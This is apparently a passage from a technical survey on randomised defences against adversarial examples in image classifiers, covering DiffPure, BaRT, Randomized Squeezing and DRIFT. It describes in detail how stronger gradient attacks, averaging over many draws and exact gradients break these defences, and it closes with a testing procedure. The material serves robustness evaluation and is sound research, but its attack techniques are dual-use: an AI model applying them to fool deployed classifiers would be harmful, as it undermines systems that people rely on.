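At σ = 0.25, the strongest noise, retraining raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%, but the attack success rate also rose from 1.1% to 29.5%. The first network's resistance had no practical value, because the network performed about as well as a classifier that gives every image the same label. Such a classifier would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, and no attack could change its answer.

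In the retrained networks, attack success fell from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increased, so either the networks had not become fully invariant or training with stronger noise had made them more robust in some other way. Clean accuracy also fell by 27 points. Stronger noise makes gradients less reliable, and an attack limited to 100 steps may have missed some perturbations. The table therefore supports a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that retraining removes all the protection.

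The effect was stronger with BaRT's transformations. The researchers used up to six of them on Imagenette: noise, Gaussian blur, median blur, swirl, reduced colour precision, and a change to the image's frequency components. The retrained classifier had a clean accuracy above 90%, compared with 96.9% for the undefended network. An AutoPGD attack with 200 steps and one draw per step succeeded against it on nearly every image.

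Stopping the retraining early did not give a good compromise between robustness and accuracy. Gao and colleagues tracked both during training and found that robustness dropped significantly before the network recovered most of its accuracy.

This experiment covered a much smaller randomisation space than the full BaRT. It applied a fixed set of transformations in random order, so six of them could appear in only 720 orders, though each also had random settings. Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to test all 25 transformations, but they expected the result to hold for the full set.

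Sitawarin and colleagues' results support that expectation only in part. Their tuned defence drew from 33 types of transformation, and they had trained its classifier on transformed images. It kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette against standard EOT, even with twice the perturbation budget. Retraining had therefore not made the draws similar enough for ordinary attacks to work, but the draws shared enough weaknesses for a better attack to reduce accuracy to 6.3%.

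### More noise, larger perturbations

A defender can avoid retraining by keeping the transformations mild. Randomized Squeezing, one such defence by Sharad and colleagues, adds a random amount between −δ and δ to every pixel value, then reduces the image's colour precision or smooths it. This "squeezing" is meant to remove details that an attacker could exploit. The defence works with an existing network and runs it once per image.

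In the first tests, attackers knew the network but not the defence. On ImageNet, squeezing to 5 bits per colour gave an average accuracy of 30.6% across nine attacks, and adding noise with δ = 0.1 raised this to 68.0%. Noise alone gave 67.8%, so squeezing added only 0.2 percentage points. Combining noise with squeezing lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 69.4% to 63.0%.

More noise slowed white-box attacks but did not stop them. The researchers attacked 100 ImageNet images and recorded the network's confidence in the attacker's chosen label. Without noise, the attack reached 80% confidence in fewer than 20 steps. Reaching 60% took about 45 steps with δ = 0.1 and about 140 with δ = 0.2, which is still few for an attacker with a copy of the network.

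The size of the perturbation is a more serious obstacle, because extra computing time cannot increase the size the attacker is allowed. Against defences without randomness, perturbations with a normalised Euclidean length below 0.02 were enough to make the classifier highly confident in the wrong label. Against Randomized Squeezing, the length had to exceed 0.025 at a noise level of δ = 0.1 and 0.035 at δ = 0.2. The attacker therefore needed a perturbation at least 75% larger at δ = 0.2 than against the defences without randomness.

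With a fixed limit on perturbation size, the attack would then fail on some images. The experiment does not show how many, because Sharad and colleagues let the perturbation grow until the attack succeeded. Their attack also predates Sitawarin and colleagues' improvements, which might find smaller perturbations that work. Still, these measurements are evidence that noise can do more than make gradients unreliable, at least while the network has not learned to ignore it. The noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

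### Randomising over independent subproblems

Gao and colleagues suggest randomising which task the classifier performs. The defender would divide the original problem into independent parts, each sufficient to identify the correct label, and choose one at random. For example, the parts might be different frequency bands for a system that recognises spoken keywords, or different kinds of sensor or separate patches of an image for a vision system. The defender could also send each input to one of several networks that do not share weaknesses.

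If each part relied on different evidence, training could make every draw accurate without making the draws alike. If no perturbation fooled more than one part, the attacker would have to guess which one the defence would use. The researchers did not build or test such a defence, and they describe designing one as an open problem.

Even with independence, protection depends on how the budget limits the attacker. Suppose a defence randomly chooses one of four separate regions of an image and ignores the rest. Under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, an attacker can perturb all four regions by the full amount, since changing one region uses up none of the budget for the others. The image then contains a separate attack for each region, so choosing a region at random gives no protection.

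A limit on the total straight-line distance would force an attacker to divide the perturbation budget among the regions. With an even split over four regions, each would get half the distance available to an attack on one region. Under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, each would get a quarter. Overlapping frequency bands may also have to share the usual per-value limit, because their perturbations add up at the same points in the signal.

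Each part must also contain enough information for an accurate answer. A classifier that sees only one patch of a photograph may miss the object, and a defence that uses a single random patch would then make errors even without an attack. Levine and Feizi's method for resisting stickers votes over every band of the image, so it doesn't rely on any one part or need random draws.

Separate networks can each use the whole image, but it is harder to keep them from sharing weaknesses, as Dbouk and Shanbhag found with networks trained to rely on different features.

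## Diffusion purification and how much of its noise matters

A classifier retrained on transformed images learns to ignore the transformations. Diffusion purification instead uses a separate image generator to clean each image before it reaches the classifier, which is not retrained. Cleaning each image uses hundreds of thousands of random numbers. In 2022 this defence seemed to protect better than the best adversarial training, but stronger attacks have since removed about a third of the robust accuracy first reported. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining robust accuracy depends on the attacker not knowing the noise.

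### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. When it starts from pure noise and works in many small steps, it generates new pictures. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean manipulated images. Their defence, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the submitted image x, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε contains a fresh, normally distributed random number for every pixel value, and α sets how much of the image remains.
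2. Remove the noise in small steps. At each step the diffusion model nudges the image towards something more like a natural picture, and the procedure adds a little fresh noise.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stopped adding noise a tenth of the way from a clean image to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the scale from 0 to 255, five times the attacker's usual budget of 8. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation without erasing the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only bring the distributions of clean and perturbed images closer together.

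DiffPure adds random noise at the start and again at each of 100 denoising steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so one run uses 101 × 3,072 ≈ 310,000 random numbers, whereas a random rotation needs only one. A large space is not enough to show that a defence works, because dropping random pixels also had a vast number of possible masks and failed completely. But DiffPure's noise has more influence on the result. Each step starts from the output of the last, so early random numbers affect which details the diffusion model fills in later.

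On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had an accuracy of 89.0% without an attack and 70.6% under AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. DiffPure took 10.6 seconds per image, about 190 times as long as the classifier alone.

### Better gradients and better attacks

Attacking DiffPure with PGD requires the gradient through all 100 denoising steps. Calculating it directly means storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than a typical graphics card has. Nie and colleagues avoided this storage with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process. The method gives the right gradient in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

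In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the 100 denoising steps with 20 larger ones when computing gradients and calculated the gradient of this shorter process directly, but they tested the finished perturbations on the full defence. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed the exact gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

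| Source | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD-200 with EOT-20 | Adjoint | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shorter process | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD-200 with EOT-20 | Shorter process | 46.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD-20 with EOT-10 | Exact | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD-200 with EOT-20 | Exact | 48.9% |

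The original test used a poor gradient and an unsuitable attack, and fixing only one of them helped little. PGD with the adjoint gradient did worse than the original attack, and AutoAttack with the better gradient gained only 7 points, while PGD with the better gradient gained 24 points. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), standard attack suites fail against diffusion purification because gradients vanish or explode over the many steps, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the purification is random.

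AutoAttack also accepted a perturbation if the classifier misclassified it once, as it had against random transformations. Liu and colleagues changed it to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one that fooled the classifier most often. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell from 62.1% to 56.3%, close to the PGD result with a similar amount of averaging.

The two lowest figures in the table agree within sampling error, since Lee and Kim used 512 images and Liu and colleagues used 1,024. The figures for a larger classifier also fell with each evaluation. Nie and colleagues reported 71.3%, Lee and Kim reported 51.1%, and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.8% using PGD with the full gradient and many draws and steps.

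Weak attacks therefore accounted for at least a third of the original figure. The share was 34% for the smaller classifier, whose accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.8%, and 36% for the larger one. DiffPure went from 5 points ahead of adversarial training to well behind it. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD.

The true robustness may be lower still. Liu and colleagues' longer attack used 20 times as many gradients as their shorter one and reduced accuracy by another 7 points, with no sign of levelling off. This matters most for ImageNet, where long attacks take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% accuracy there, close to the original 40.9%, but could run only 20 steps. When Liu and colleagues tested their own ImageNet version of the defence, accuracy was 46.9% after 20 steps with 10 draws each and 35.3% after 200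 steps with 20 draws each. The longer test took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

### A few repeating noise patterns

Lucas and colleagues tested whether DiffPure needs its enormous randomisation space. They had earlier compared fixed and fresh noise in randomised smoothing and found almost no difference in robust accuracy. For DiffPure, they reset the random seed so that the defence used the same noise every time, then tried versions that cycled through 2 to 100 seeds. They attacked each version with AutoPGD from AutoAttack.

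| Noise patterns in the cycle | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

The version with one pattern kept 76% of the full defence's robust accuracy, so Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection came from the denoising rather than the randomness. Three patterns appeared to protect as well as an effectively unlimited number.

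But 88% is almost the same as DiffPure's 89% accuracy with no attack. The attack hardly worked on the full defence, so it could not show whether fresh noise protects better than three patterns do.

An upper bound on robust accuracy, calculated as for boosted adversarial training, shows that the attack missed effective perturbations even in the small spaces. If an attacker who knows the patterns targets only one of them, accuracy falls to 67% under that pattern and is at most about 89% under the others. The robust accuracy of a defence that uses all patterns equally often is therefore at most about 78% with two patterns and 82% with three, but the measured values were 83% and 88%. An attacker who could also predict the order of the cycle would face a single pattern each time and bring accuracy back down to 67%.

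### Attackers who know the random values

Liu and colleagues kept the full randomisation space but told the attacker which random values the defence would use. Their version of DiffPure used a smaller diffusion model and had an accuracy of 85.9% without an attack. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, and the attacker always knew both the diffusion model and the classifier.

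| Random values the attacker also knew | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| All noise | 16.8% |

An attacker who knew the starting noise gained only 2 points and one who knew the later noise gained 12, but one who knew both gained 30. When the attacker knows only one, the other still changes the purified image enough to make many perturbations fail. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that adds noise only at the start, not during the denoising steps, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

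They concluded that the defence relies mainly on randomness to steer attackers away from the most effective directions, and that it is poor at removing perturbations. The denoising still helps somewhat, because the classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 0%.

Unless the random number generator is predictable or its seed leaks, this is a test of the mechanism and not a realistic attack.

### How noise shapes the purified image

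*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* examined how purification changes images that are close to one another. When the noise was fixed and the input varied within the range of a typical attack, purification moved the inputs in nearly the same direction, with a mean correlation of 0.93. When the input was fixed and the noise varied, the correlation fell to 0.22.

The varied inputs lay at an average straight-line distance of about 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same noise reduced this distance to 0.24, while using fresh noise for each input increased it to 3.28. Measured as variance, the noise influenced the purified image about 170 times as much as the change in the input did.

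The defence replaces the attacker's small change with a much larger random one, which an ordinary classifier usually tolerates because nobody designed it to cause an error. In these results, the attacked images were at a distance of 1.08 from the clean ones before purification and 3.64 after it. This contradicts the intuitive account, in which the diffusion model returns a perturbed image to the original.

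The shrinkage explains the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise. If purification reduces a perturbation to about a quarter of its size, a budget of 8/255 becomes roughly 2/255 at the classifier. This estimate is rough because the attacker looks for directions that shrink less than average. Still, robustness under fixed noise followed the shrinkage closely. As the number of noise steps increased from 10 to 150, the average size of a small random perturbation after purification fell from 55% to 20% of the original, and robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

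Against an attacker who knows every random value, accuracy was 23.7% at the usual setting of 100 steps. It was higher, at 34.9%, when the researchers left out the starting noise and ran only the denoising steps, so the starting noise does not help against this attacker.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Lucas and colleagues found that most of the robustness remained when the noise was fixed, but in the other two experiments most of it disappeared. The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know the noise and when the attack and the test used the same noise.

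| Experiment | Attack on fresh noise | Noise unknown | Same noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | AutoPGD | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* | PGD with EOT | 59.3% | 23.7% | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD-20 with EOT-10 | 47.3% | 16.8% | 36% |

In the "same noise" column, the attacker does not have to guess anything, so randomness cannot explain the gap between 67% and 17–24%. The most likely explanation is how the gradient was computed. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code and the attack from the original tests, so they probably used the adjoint method too. Lee and Kim found that this method can make a defence look stronger than it is even when denoising adds no noise. They measured robust accuracy for such a version at 70.5% with the adjoint gradient and 36.0% with the exact one. Liu and colleagues'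 smaller diffusion model may also account for some of the gap.

The experiments may also have differed in which noise they fixed. Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the original method also adds noise at every denoising step. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fixing only the starting noise would have changed accuracy by about 2 points. The actual change was 21 points, so resetting the seed probably fixed the later noise too.

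The claim that denoising alone provides most of DiffPure's robustness no longer holds when the attack uses accurate gradients. However, even a very small set of noise patterns can hinder a weak attack. If two patterns move the image in nearly unrelated directions, an attack that switches between them at each step receives conflicting gradients, which helps explain this effect.

### Hidden perturbations or real protection

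*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* counts robustness as genuine only if it survives when the noise is fixed. It classifies the rest as gradient masking, where an attack fails because it lacks a useful gradient. But the rest is also real protection if the attacker cannot learn the noise and no single perturbation within the budget works under many noise patterns.

Such perturbations may exist even if the purified images differ greatly, because the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them. A more direct test is whether perturbations made for one fixed noise pattern also work under another. When the researchers tried this, the perturbations lowered accuracy from about 86% to 23.7% under the pattern they were made for, but only to 77.4% under the other.

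The three networks trained to disagree also showed little transfer, yet a better attack found perturbations that fooled all three on most images. The same may be partly true here. Averaging over draws lowered accuracy to 59.3% in the same study, and Liu and colleagues' longer attack lowered the accuracy of their similar defence to 41.0%. Shared perturbations are evidently much more common than the transfer test suggests.

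Liu and colleagues looked for a single attack direction that works against all noise by averaging the gradient over 128 sets of noise. When they moved 128 images along the resulting direction, the loss rose only moderately, while a direction fitted to one known set of noise raised it steeply. They argue that this contradicts the idea that such a shared direction exists. But a single gradient step is a weak way to search for one, and the experiment measured loss rather than errors. An attack with hundreds of steps might find perturbations that the first gradient does not point to.

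Their accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how much protection the attacker's uncertainty provides. The attacker caused errors on an extra 69% of images when it knew all the noise, compared with 39% for the short attack and 45% for the long one when it didn't. The ratio of these gains suggests that DiffPure's 310,000 random numbers gave about as much protection as 1.5 to 1.8 choices with no overlap, though better attacks could change either side of the ratio.

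Voting also tests how much unpredictability matters, because purifying an image several times and combining the results makes the answer more predictable. When Lee and Kim did this, robust accuracy stayed about the same, and clean accuracy rose by 8 points in one setting with 40 runs. This suggests that unpredictability is not the main protection, since reducing it should then have lowered robust accuracy. The noise still has to vary between the runs in the vote, so the result does not imply that a single fixed pattern would work as well.

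### Adding noise or improving the denoising

Nie and colleagues' strongest evidence for randomness was a version of DiffPure that adds noise at the start but none during denoising. Its robust accuracy was 39.9%, 31 points below the full defence. Under Lee and Kim's attack, the gap was only 11 points, with the full defence at 46.8% and the version without denoising noise at 36.0%, though the latter also used larger denoising steps. When Lee and Kim doubled the number of noise steps at the start and used five denoising steps in both versions, robust accuracy was 50.4% with noise during denoising and 51.3% without it. Nie and colleagues' weak attack had made the noise during denoising look far more valuable than it was.

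Liu and colleagues added more noise during denoising. DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, but its clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.3%. This test used the shorter attack with 10 draws per step, so the gain may partly reflect noisier gradients. Nie and colleagues had randomised the amount of starting noise. A small variation raised measured accuracy from 70.6% to 72.1%, a change within the spread between runs, and a larger variation lowered it to 69.2%.

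Improving the diffusion model itself worked better. Liu and colleagues trained it on images containing adversarial perturbations as well as ordinary noise, and reshaped the perturbations so that their values followed a normal distribution. Under the longer attack, robust accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.8%, with no loss of clean accuracy. In smaller versions of the defence, the same training also raised robust accuracy against an attacker who knew all the noise, so at least part of the benefit does not depend on keeping the noise secret.

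## Testing whether a defence has enough randomness

Stronger attacks reduced DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to below 50%, with no change to the defence. An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a high figure may mean that the random draws protect the classifier, or only that the attack was weak. A tester can distinguish the two by varying the randomness and the attack separately.

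### A procedure in six steps

Steps 1 and 3 below come from the 2019 guidance of Carlini and colleagues. The order matters because a fault in the attack, if missed in step 1, makes the defence look stronger in every later result.

1. Fix the randomness. Use one known draw for both the attack and the test, so that the attacker has nothing to guess. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, although an adversarially trained classifier will keep some accuracy even against a sound attack. Once the attack works, bring the randomness back gradually. If the success rate doesn't fall, the draws are too similar to hinder the attacker.
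2. Run plain PGD with one draw per step and many small steps. The steps average over the draws, so this may already break the defence. Double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
3. Raise the number of draws per step until robust accuracy stops falling. If it is still falling at the largest number tested, more draws would probably lower it further.
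4. If there are few enough random choices to list, attack each one alone, then in groups, then all together. The average over all of them can miss a perturbation that fools only some, which is how ARC beat averaged PGD. For each image, keep the perturbation that fools the largest share of draws.
5. Measure transfer. Make a perturbation for one draw, then test it on that draw and on others. High transfer means the draws add little protection. Low transfer is weaker evidence, because a joint attack may find shared perturbations that attacks on single draws miss.
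6. Compare the defence with a deterministic twin, which uses a fixed seed or averages over a fixed set of draws. If the twin is about as robust, the protection doesn't come from the attacker's uncertainty.

### Faulty gradients and lucky draws

Step 3 can't repair an attack that fails step 1. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, re-tested the defence from *Stochastic Security*, which cleans each image in 1,500 noisy steps guided by an energy-based model. Earlier attackers had replaced the gradient of this process with an approximation. Against a version of the defence with smoother activation functions, the approximate attack left 49.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an attack using the exact gradient left 6.1%. Both attacks averaged over 20 draws per step, and using more draws with the approximation would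 only have estimated the wrong gradient more precisely.

The same method reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 41.8% on CIFAR-10. On 100 ImageNet images it left 22%, whereas DiffPure's designers had reported 40.9%.

A tester also needs fresh random draws to score the finished perturbations. *DiffAttack* reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues re-tested the attack's perturbations, accuracy was 55.5% on one fresh draw and 61.6% when they combined 50. They warn that counting an image as broken at its first error during the attack exaggerates the attack's success.

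Scoring with one draw per image is also unreliable on small samples. In three runs on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 draws combined into one answer. But combining draws changes the defence, so if the real classifier answers after a single draw, the tester should instead average the error rate over many separate draws.

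### A worked example with four filters

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tried to make a small randomisation space work by training its members to differ. Their defence puts a small filter in front of an existing classifier, picking one of four filters at random for each run. Training penalises pairs of filters whose gradients point in similar directions, with similarity measured by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients.

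Under an attack that averaged over draws, a ResNet-v2 with four filters kept 3.7% accuracy on ImageNet when trained without the penalties and 53.8% when trained with them, although the number of random choices was the same. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the attack used only five draws per step, which may be enough when the filters' gradients agree but too few when they differ.

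Guesmi and Shafique then varied the number of draws per step against a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

| Perturbation budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the two larger budgets, robust accuracy fell by 19 points between 5 and 20 draws, including about 6 points between 10 and 20. The figures of 38.6% and 18.5% are therefore upper bounds, and more draws would probably lower them. The main result for this network, 56.7% at a budget of 4/255, came from the five-draw attack.

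If a defence has only four filters and they are equally likely, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient without sampling, by taking one gradient through each filter. This takes less computation than five random draws, which leave out at least one filter 77% of the time. An attack with 40 exact steps needs 160 gradients, compared with 800 for the 20-draw attack, so the attacker could use those 800 gradients to take 200 smaller exact steps instead. The four filters also form only 15 possible groups, few enough to attack each one separately.

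Guesmi and Shafique measured transfer by testing perturbations made for one of the transformer's filters against the other three. Accuracy was 71–77%, not far below the 80.5% without an attack. They left out the results for each filter against its own perturbations, so their table doesn't show how robust a single filter is. Even if every attack had fooled its own filter on every image, choosing among the four at random would still have kept accuracy at about 54% or more.

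The 20-draw attack got well below that, so it must have found perturbations that fool several filters at once. On images that the classifier first got right, it fooled roughly two of the four filters on average. (This is approximate, because the 82.0% in the table is higher than the accuracy without an attack, which suggests that the tests used different images.)

The theory behind the defence doesn't rule out a perturbation that works against all four filters. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem only limits how well a perturbation made for one filter transfers to the others. Suppose the four gradients are equally large and unrelated. If the classifier is roughly linear, following their average makes half as much progress against each filter as attacking that filter alone. A joint attack with a budget of 8/255 is then about as strong against each filter as a dedicated attack with a budget of 4/255.

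They also checked the gradients by comparing them with measured changes in the loss and by plotting the loss around an image. The plot, averaged over 128 draws, looked smooth. These checks make a broken gradient unlikely, but they can't show that five draws per step are enough to estimate the gradient. In another test, they replaced the filters' gradients with an approximation, and the ResNet-v2 kept 60.2% accuracy. Accuracy under the exact gradients was lower, at 53.8%, so that is the figure to use.

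A deterministic version would run all four filters and average the outputs, at four times the computation. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an averaging defence. It shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit, then realigns and averages the network's internal features. The attacker had the gradient through every shifted copy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.4% accuracy under PGD-100 without the shifts and 52.4% with them.

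The defence makes no random draws, so those six points can't come from the attacker having to guess. The 52.4% is still an upper bound. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.8% in tests where the attacker did not have gradients through every copy.

### Checks on a network of oscillators

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports a broader set of attacks on a very different defence, oscillatory predictive learning. The defence's network consists of simulated oscillators that influence one another, and their starting states are the only source of randomness. The table compares this evaluation with DRIFT's.

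| Step | DRIFT | Oscillatory predictive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed draw known to the attacker | Missing | Missing |
| Many small steps | 40 steps, five draws each | Up to 100 steps, five draws each |
| More draws per step | 5, 10 and 20, still falling | 20, but only in AutoAttack |
| Choices attacked singly and together | Singly, and together by sampling | Too many starting states to list |
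| Transfer between draws | Between filters | Missing |
| Deterministic twin | Missing | One run, trained differently |

On CIFAR-10, the oscillator network kept 76.1% accuracy under the longest PGD attack and 76.6% under AutoAttack. The two attacks differ in too many ways for these similar results to show that extra draws don't matter. A sweep like the one for DRIFT, with everything else held constant, would test whether they do.

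Perturbations made for an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy more, to 70.6%. A white-box attacker could submit exactly the same images, so both white-box attacks had missed perturbations that work. Carlini and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that a gradient attack needs improving, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* says that stronger attacks may lower the figure further. Counting an image as safe only if it survives all the attacks would give a tighter bound with no extra computation.

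The Square attack, which uses no gradients, left the classifier with 81.8% accuracy. The paper presents this as reassuring, since a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one suggests that the gradients are unreliable. But this check is weak evidence for a stochastic defence. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail, so the Square attack could do badly even if the gradients were unreliable.

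The closest deterministic equivalent is a network trained without random starting states. Its robust accuracy was 76.8%, almost the same as the random version's. This is only weak evidence that the randomness contributes little, because the training settings differed and results varied widely between runs. Two random versions with identical listed settings scored 75.9% and 30.1%. A more informative test would take one trained network, fix its starting state, tell the attacker what that state is, and repeat the attack.

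The paper compares the oscillator network's 76.6% accuracy with 71.3% for DiffPure, but later attacks had already cut DiffPure's figure by more than 20 points. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing a new defence with the lowest accuracy measured for the old one. By that standard, the oscillator network's lead is larger than the paper states, even using the transfer result of 70.6%, although the network's true accuracy remains uncertain.

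### What standard attacks do by default

AutoAttack has a standard version for deterministic classifiers and a version for stochastic ones. The standard version runs four attacks, including Square. The stochastic version runs only AutoPGD, with two loss functions, and averages over 20 draws per step by default. For DRIFT, it was not clear that 20 draws were enough at the larger budgets.

AutoPGD's automatic step size can also weaken the attack on a randomised defence. At set points during the attack, AutoPGD halves the step if the loss has risen on fewer than 75% of recent steps, then returns to the image with the highest loss so far. When the loss depends on random draws, it can fall by chance, and the highest loss recorded may also be due to chance. The attack may then shrink its steps too early or restart from a poor image. Running plain PGD as well, with several step sizes, guards against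 this.

Many researchers use fewer than 20 draws to save computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested an attack that makes perturbations through a diffusion model and transfers them to other defences. Increasing the number of draws from one to five improved transfer substantially, while increasing it from five to ten added little and greatly lengthened the running time. Five draws was a sensible default for that attack, but using five on DRIFT overstated its accuracy by at least 19 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The number of draws therefore has to be chosen by testing a range of values on the defence being evaluated.

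### Gradient variance as a measure

A sweep is slow, so a quick measure of effective randomness would be useful. In 2019, *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* proposed using the standard deviation of the input gradient across draws, averaged over pixel values. The paper's defence divides a network into blocks, trains several versions of each block, and picks one version per block at random, so two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible networks.

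The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of targeted PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several budgets.

| Defence | Gradient deviation | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Activation pruning | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Random dropout, 70% | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| Switching, 100 networks | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| Switching, 900 networks | 0.80 | 69.7% |

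Gradient deviation has a clear advantage over counting choices because it hardly rises when a defender adds more networks of the same kind. Increasing the number of networks from 100 to 900 raised it by only 8%.

But noisy gradients would defeat the attack used in these tests in any case. It took 100 steps of size 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each step was more than three times the budget of 8/255. The final perturbation would then reflect only one noisy gradient, as in the attack on resizing and padding. Such an attack fails more often as the gradients vary more, even if some perturbation would fool most of the networks. Averaging ten gradients per step helped only slightly, and the paper cautions that a defence can seem to resist averaging when it does not.

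The standard deviation also does not distinguish gradients that vary in length from gradients that vary in direction. Random Logit Scaling, the defence of Dashtbani and colleagues, uses a random multiplier. With two labels, this multiplier changes the gradient's length from draw to draw but not its direction. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so it takes the same steps as it would without the defence, however large the standard deviation.

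The angle between gradients, which DRIFT uses, avoids this problem but is still a poor guide to how many errors an attack will cause. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, perturbations made for two different noise patterns had a mean correlation of 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation only to 0.17, yet robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.3%.

The same paper offers an explanation based on a model in which a perturbation has almost no effect until it goes far enough in a particular harmful direction, and then succeeds. The researchers tested this on 1,000 images by gradually turning random perturbations towards a harmful direction, and for most images accuracy dropped abruptly. A slightly better attack can therefore cause many more errors while the gradients still look nearly unrelated. Gradient variation can help a tester choose the step size and the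 number of draws, but the tester has to measure the protection itself by counting errors on fresh draws.
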